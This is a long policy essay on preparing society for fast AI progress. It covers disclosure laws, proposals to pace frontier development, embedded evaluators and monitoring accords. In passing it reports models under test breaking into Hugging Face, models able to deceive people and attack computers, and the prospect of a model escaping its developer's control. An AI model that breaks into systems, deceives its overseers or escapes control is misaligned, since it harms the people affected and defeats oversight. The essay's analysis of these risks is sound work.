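Gradual release makes each step smaller, but it doesn't necessarily make progress slower. Suppose a school needs a year to rework its exams and retrain its staff after each big improvement in AI, and a big improvement arrives every six months. After two years it has had four years' worth of work to do, so it is two years behind. In general,

backlog = *T* × (*a* / *d* − 1)

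where *T* is the time since the improvements began, *a* is the work that each one creates and *d* is the gap between them. The formula applies when *a* is larger than *d*; otherwise the school keeps up.

If the developer halves the size of each improvement and releases one every three months, *a* and *d* both halve and the school is still two years behind. It catches up only if AI improves more slowly or the school adapts faster.

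The formula is too pessimistic in some cases, because one adaptation can work for several models. A supervised exam, for example, works against any chatbot, however good. The formula also leaves out an advantage of small steps. A surprise does less damage when the model behind it is only slightly stronger than the last. When people can see a harm early and correct it, this advantage could matter a lot, even to a school that is falling behind.

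Altman accepted much of this in his essay. He thought a slower acceleration would be easier to make safe, and that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt. Gradual release alone can't slow frontier development. More recently, OpenAI has called for an organisation through which the world could slow it when needed, so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

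### Models that stay inside the company

The case for iterative deployment also depends on the public having access to something close to the best models. But developers often use a model internally first, and may never release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

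Delaying a model's public release can let staff find faults before customers do and give defenders a head start, as it did with Mythos Preview. But the longer the delay, the less people can learn about the most advanced AI from the products they use. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. If a company releases each model two months after its staff start using it, the company's best model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the public's best model can. With a one-year delay, it can handle tasks eight times as long.

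On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. This let mathematicians judge the model's work even though they could not use the model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

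OpenAI had anticipated something like this in its statement on safety, which said that if a future model was too risky to release, the company might instead release tools or technologies the model had developed. That would bring some of the benefits but teach the public very little about the model's other abilities, because the company would choose what to show. For example, a proof in topology wouldn't help a hospital work out whether its computers are safe.

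An AI model used only inside a company can also speed up AI research, which leaves society less time to prepare. People outside the company can't learn about this from experience, so they depend on what the company tells them.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 partly for this purpose. The company announced that the institute's goal is to "tell the world what we're learning" about the challenges of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on them. In the same announcement, the company asked who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively.

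Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute. It began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing teams, which test models for dangerous abilities, study how people use AI and track its economic effects. The institute also hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek to study how very capable AI could change the economy. Anthropic also promised that the institute would listen to workers and communities facing disruption and that what it heard would influence the company's choices, though this is much harder to check than a publication record.

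Its most relevant work so far, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power. The Rundown AI reports that, on the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

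A legislator would learn more about whether research is becoming automated from those two numbers than from most company statements about the future. However, a model may not be a good judge of its own contribution.

Anthropic also let METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend about 11 weeks examining its internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that until then the public had learned about such things mainly from the companies.

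But outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This explanation is plausible, and it makes early warning difficult, because the details that would best convince the public that research is speeding up may also help rivals speed up.

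### OpenAI's reports on its own research

OpenAI has published two reports on how much AI is speeding up its research. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September and argues that people need to understand the likely path of frontier AI to have a say in it. It announces that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. One team had stopped holding its help sessions because researchers were increasingly taking their technical problems to the agents.

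The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. These are its main figures, as The Rundown AI and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, give them:

| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on delegated tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on delegated tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
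| Success at checking training runs | – | 79% |
| Success at writing inference code, which runs finished models | – | 25% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | – | $2,400 |

OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks its researchers delegated also changed, so the doubling in the first row may exaggerate how much the agents improved. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of the work and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents haven't improved at either task. Better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the doubling.

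In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from its work on GPT-6 Astra, but said its coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The reports have some weaknesses as public warnings. OpenAI released the first one over a holiday weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in a blog post that day that it didn't spell out "RSI", its abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. A school governor or a hospital manager would struggle to find anything in it to act on.

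Legislators could use such figures more easily if companies measured the same thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested triggering new rules when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers, which would require an agreed measure. Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks its staff chose to delegate. A company could score 90% on OpenAI's measure while delegating almost nothing. OpenAI has argued that developers should be legally required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public, and a common definition would be the first thing to put in such a law.

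### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most detailed American disclosure law for frontier developers. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. These developers must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change (a term the law doesn't define), publish the change and the reasons for it.

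A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The large companies must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The public learns much less about internal models. Large developers send summaries of those risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Legislators had considered making the assessments public, but a later analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that made the summaries confidential. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

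New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act is broader and requires notice when a model's training exceeds a set amount of computing power.

| Law | What the developer discloses | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Transparency report on a new model | The public | By release |
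| California SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public | From January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | The state | Within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred |
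| EU AI Act | Summary of the data used in training | The public | By release |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed, or will pass, the computing threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Without undue delay |

These laws give governments much that they lacked in 2024. California's emergency office may now learn of a dangerous internal model before anyone else outside the company. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly report on safety incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so other organisations can eventually learn from those incidents.

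SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees could give warning earlier than any scheduled report, but legislators removed the protection for contractors.

### Warnings that the laws would miss

The hospitals that need 24 months to replace their outdated software would get little help from SB 53. A transparency report may appear on the day of release, which gives them no notice. The confidential summaries could reach the state months earlier, but officials would have to decide to warn the hospitals, and would need enough detail to tell them what to fix. The European notice can arrive before a model is finished, but it shows how much computing power the training used, which is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

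Although vague, OpenAI's public warning in December 2025 that its coming models might reach "high" cyber capability was therefore more useful to defenders than a report on release day would have been. The company gave the warning voluntarily.

The call-centre town would learn even less from the laws. A voice system that replaces 2,400 workers but works properly and causes no deaths poses no catastrophic risk under California's definition, and nothing about it counts as a safety incident under New York's. The developer could comply with all three laws without ever mentioning jobs. SB 53 would not protect employees who leaked the trial results to the town's college.

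This gap is partly deliberate. Amodei lists transparency laws and collecting data on how AI affects work as separate measures. A law that combined the two might have been harder to pass. It would also have raised a practical problem, because developers often don't know who will buy their models.

A narrower reporting duty would be easier to meet. Three months before a major release, developers could send a labour department their test results for the occupations in which customers already hand whole tasks to AI, such as customer service and programming. They could share the results in confidence if necessary, then publish them on release. The department would still have to judge how quickly employers would buy the model, but colleges could begin planning courses before the first layoffs.

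## Should developers slow down until society is readier?

Three months' notice of a release would help a college plan its courses. It would do much less for hospitals that need two years to replace old software, because several stronger models would arrive before they finished. Developers could also deliberately slow the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development, which people in the industry call pacing.

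There are two reasons to slow down, and people often confuse them. Researchers may need more time to make AI safe, mainly by learning to align and monitor it, and everyone else may need more time to deliberate about AI and adapt to it. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, only the second reason would remain, because a perfectly obedient model could still put a town's call-centre staff out of work within a year. The two reasons also call for different kinds of waiting. A company that studies a new model in secret for three months gains time for safety research, but a hospital that hasn't heard of the model can't use those months to prepare for it.

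### How slowing down became a mainstream proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that both "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up (quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). Scientific American reported that the company suggested a global mechanism, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed.

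On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By 2 August, 1,324 had signed, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

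OpenAI backed the letter as a company. It said in a statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI might one day speed up model development so much that the world would need to pace it. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and the incident helped motivate much of what its leaders and their rivals proposed afterwards. Sam Altman then gave the second reason for slowing down, saying developers might have to do so to allow "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

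In "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, Pachocki argued for slowing down mainly because the problems of alignment and monitoring are unsolved, and less because society is unprepared.

Six days later, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thinks studying the alignment of the weak models of 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the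 danger. He also argues that society needs time for public deliberation, but gives this less weight.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, disagreed. Washington then dismissed the call as a hoax.

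The US government nevertheless brought the industry together. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

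None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or prepares hospitals, schools or workers for it. The Accord covers safe development and is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It mentions laws only as something that may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

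On 30 November, Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a shorter proposal the same day. They want to limit how much smarter AI becomes than people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as "human capabilities grow". *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) says that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far it advances. Their proposal makes some allowance for the second reason, since the limit would depend partly on people's own abilities.

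### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

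In November he turned part of this into five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to government or licensed testers, who could block training as well as release |
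| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders the kind of access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Stop training or deployment at set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match |

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Companies have used AI for years for mundane work such as filtering training data, and Amodei sees no harm in that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, without anyone understanding how. To keep companies from reaching that point, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

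A 90-day wait wouldn't delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the old one. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast. During a wait of *w* days, the researchers do work that the new model would have let them finish in *w*/*k* days, so

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

A 90-day wait delays research by 18 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, and by 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI contributes little, and much more as recursive self-improvement accelerates, which is when slowing down would be most useful. The formula assumes that the company does nothing to compensate, such as saving up computing power for when the wait ends.

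Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. Amodei thinks even this short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor, and gives people some time to study it first.

The company has taken several other steps on its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January to strengthen security and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could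 drop them. Only the pause in releases directly gives people outside the company more time, and nobody knows how long it will last.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the 14 days almost insultingly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days at most, or 42 days by the formula above if each new model doubled the speed of research. This is a fair measure of how little time the waits would gain, but it is a weaker objection to the other purpose Amodei gives, because two weeks may be long enough to notice that a model behaves badly before anyone asks it to help build the next.

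### What a company can achieve alone

The main obstacle to slowing down is competition. Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to act in a way that leaves both worse off. In this invented example, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers combine a company's profits with its own interest in avoiding a disaster, and higher numbers are better for the company.

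| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer to slow together and get 3. A promise to slow doesn't help, since each has the same reason to break it. If a law took 2 points from any company that raced, both would slow, because racing would then get a company 2 instead of 3 if the other slowed, and −1 instead of 0 if the other raced.

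But the bosses of these companies may be more afraid of what they might build than the payoffs in the table reflect. Suppose this fear makes racing ahead of a slower rival worth only 2 to each of them. Each would then prefer to slow down if the other does too. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Good evidence about each other would then be enough, without a fine. The quick support for Amodei's September essay fits this version of the game, though a company risks very little by supporting a slowdown in public.

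A developer that slows down alone achieves less because its competitors keep advancing. If the leading developer is two months ahead and stops completely, its closest competitor reaches the same point two months later. Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He regards a six-week delay as a lot in such a race, but the world might gain less than six weeks if a competitor takes the lead, and that competitor may be less careful.

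Slowing down still has some benefits. A company that slows down and survives shows that it can be done, which makes it harder for rivals to claim they have no choice. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, so investors evidently didn't expect the steps to cost it much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. OpenAI had also paused part of its training in August, before any agreement existed. A delay at the leading company also slows its rivals if they learn partly from its models.

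Häggström rejects the whole calculation. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Some people now call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in its defence. Much depends on whether stopping raises awareness. A leading developer's sudden closure could achieve far more than the two months in the example if it persuaded governments to act. Otherwise, the company would have given up its influence over other developers for very little.

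### How evaluators could make promises checkable

A company can't easily tell whether its rival is keeping a promise to slow down, because it sees the rival's products perhaps months after the work that went into them. Embedded evaluators would shorten that delay. They are outsiders, such as METR staff, who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to this in September. By November, the company had begun working with such evaluators.

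Nobody could tell from outside Anthropic whether it had kept to the 14-day wait. An on-site evaluator could check the records of which model ran which jobs, talk to the researchers and ask, for example, why a new model was editing training code on the third day. If evaluators at two companies each reported that the company was keeping to its wait, both companies would have a reason to keep waiting.

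The evaluator would have to make some hard judgements. Anthropic's rule allows a new model to do safety and security research, but a better method for finding errors in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes a similar point about its preferred regime, in which outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk and would have to be able to tell when staff are using AI to automate research. Choosing that maximum is also hard. Under one illustrative limit, less than 1% existential risk a month, a company that stayed just below the limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year.

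Evaluators can also depend too much on the company they examine. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of METR's best evidence before the public saw this autumn's assessment. The Accord calls for an independent auditor, which could mean a few visits a year instead of a permanent presence at the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but it's a good question. Bank supervision didn't prevent the crash of 2008.

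### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and a joint decision to delay better products looks a lot like such an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

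The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to something. Similar public statements don't prove that by themselves, and American courts generally let competitors campaign together for a law. But if the companies did make a private pact, good intentions might not be a defence. An engineers' society once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued in court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

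Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can share a method for detecting deception in models with little legal risk, but agreeing to hold back their next models for three months would be riskier. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on this opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators instead.

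Their caution is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover pacing could also protect an agreement to keep prices high. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. It would work whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or the friendlier version of the game. Passing a law would take longer, though, and in the meantime the suit may make companies' lawyers nervous about even harmless conversations.

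### What would a year's delay cost?

If AI is going to cure diseases, slowing down will also do harm, because some people who are ill now will die before the cures arrive. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

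A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose advanced AI would avert 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths, and that a total catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A delay then breaks even on lives when

cut in the chance of catastrophe = deaths averted per year × years of delay ÷ lives at stake

If AI would avert 6 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points, to break even. A delay that reduced the chance from 5% to 4.9% would save more lives than it lost, in expectation. If AI would avert 60 million deaths a year, nearly all deaths worldwide, the delay would have to cut the chance by 0.75 points.

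These numbers are small, but they don't settle the matter even for someone who puts the danger at several per cent, because the calculation omits a great deal. It counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9, and leaves out poverty, pain and everything else that AI might relieve or make worse. It also ignores people who aren't yet born. Including them would usually favour delay, since a catastrophe would prevent them from ever living. Delay may also do less harm than the calculation implies, because a year's delay at the frontier needn't delay cures by a year. Drug trials take years anyway, and hospitals are still learning to use the models they have. Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe before or after the delay, so the 5% is only somebody's judgement.

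The most important omission is whether anyone would use the time, since a year by itself makes nothing safer. If there is only one chance in ten that researchers and governments use it well, using it well would have to cut the danger by 0.75 points to break even, ten times as much as if good use were certain. A badly designed delay might increase the danger, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead. Society's record of using such time isn't very encouraging. There is little sign that schools or governments used GPT-2's staged release to prepare, and open-source maintainers are still far behind on the flaws that Claude has found. Safety researchers inside the companies are better placed to use a delay, because they know what they would study and have access to the models.

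The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a more impatient conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are alive now and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have about 1,400. The gamble then raises life expectancy as long as the chance *p* that AI kills everyone satisfies

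(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any *p* below about 97%.

That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it doesn't show that we should hurry regardless of the risk. If the danger is falling quickly, waiting can still be better than building it now. Once Bostrom includes progress in safety, many of his cases favour moving fast until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason, which resembles Amodei's, is that researchers learn most about safety when they have the dangerous system to study. He also warns that a pause could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly.

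His result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which is a guess about medicine that doesn't exist. It depends even more on leaving out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts them, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The acceptable delay is a brief pause in one paper and longer than our species has existed in the other, mostly because only the earlier paper counts future generations. A patient can also consent to an operation, whereas a few companies would be taking this gamble on behalf of 8 billion people, most of whom have never been asked.

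The lives at stake in a total catastrophe support the first reason for slowing, but weighing lives this way gives less support to the second, which is to help society adapt. Even if a year's delay gave hospitals time to replace their software and towns time to plan for job losses, those large benefits would hardly outweigh 6 million deaths. If the delay is meant to help society adapt, it makes more sense to hold back the particular ability that society isn't ready for. OpenAI did roughly this when it restricted Astra's most advanced hacking skills, which a cancer researcher hardly needs, and planned to let everyone use the rest.

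Holding back one skill wouldn't give the public time to deliberate. If the public is to decide whether anyone should build AI far more capable than people, it has to do so before somebody builds it. This part of the second reason therefore supports slowing frontier development itself.

### Stopping altogether, not slowing, and China

Häggström compares developers to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to drive more slowly, and Häggström wants to stop the car. Many others agree with Häggström. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. These conditions closely match the two reasons for slowing down. Both must be met, so a safe system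 that the public didn't want would stay banned.

People who favour an international halt accept that it would have serious drawbacks, but they think not halting would be worse. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets or give governments dangerous powers. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely. Waiting a few months is plainly inadequate if the danger is anywhere near what Häggström thinks, but a halt that lasted decades would be a terrible mistake if the danger is a tenth of a per cent.

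Opponents of any slowdown also have a serious case. Defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do, and a rule written this year may target the wrong danger. Some also suspect that established companies want rules that keep out newcomers. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will advance anyway. Someone who expects progress to slow by itself sees no reason to slow it deliberately. That view was easier to hold in 2025, before progress exceeded most forecasts.

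The fear of losing to China is harder to answer. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If only American companies delayed, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year would use up all of it. Amodei shares this fear and wants to keep strict export controls on advanced chips so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. The controls make a slowdown less risky, but they also give China another reason to distrust an offer to slow down.

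China's government also has reasons to slow. A model that escaped its developer's control in California could attack computers in Shanghai, and Chinese officials are unlikely to want a Chinese model to escape and do the same. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would go much further, because each country would have to let outsiders see how it uses its best models. American companies have only just begun to accept that kind of scrutiny at home.

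## Can AI companies be relied on to prepare society?

Nearly all of what AI developers have done to prepare society has been voluntary. No law required Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to defenders first or OpenAI to pause its training, and either company could do less next time.

People worry about relying on AI companies to prepare society for two reasons. Some doubt that the companies will do what they say. Others question whether a company that nobody elected has the right to shape a country's preparations at all, even if it keeps every promise. Better auditing would help with the first concern but not the second.

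### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Most of the commitments concern the models, such as promises to test them before release and protect them from theft. But the companies also agreed to research AI's risks to society, share information with governments, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

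In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because five companies with at most two points out of three can't bring the average above 21%.)

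The individual questions are more informative than the averages:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real power or resources | 2 |
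| Run a programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI and its effects | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps it sell the model, but none met the standard for helping citizens understand AI, the promise most directly related to preparing society.

These scores don't show that the companies broke half their promises, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, for example. The promises were also vague, and it is unclear how much work on "protecting children" would be enough. On such points the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against the goal. The evidence is two years old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more about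 AI's effects, including through the Anthropic Institute, so they might now score better on public understanding.

The study's most useful finding is that the White House designed the commitments without giving anyone the job of checking them, so the public still can't tell whether they changed what any company did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did to keep it. The Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 does call for an outside auditor, which is some improvement.

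### Teams that OpenAI closed or broke up

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for empowering its trust and safety team, and the company's record with related teams is uneven. It had already closed Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, and Brundage's AGI Readiness team, both in 2024. That September, it set up a mission alignment team to promote its goal of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later left.

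In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI reportedly did so at the end of July, a few weeks after models it was testing attacked Hugging Face. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

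In both accounts, senior specialists do the work within OpenAI's wider safety organisation, and the dispute is mostly about whether to call that a team. One reasonable argument for the arrangement is that engineers may never read the warnings a separate risk team writes. The argument against it is that no single group now sees all the risks together, and outsiders don't know whom to hold responsible when one is missed. Still, OpenAI found in August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused some training, so the work evidently continued after the reorganisation.

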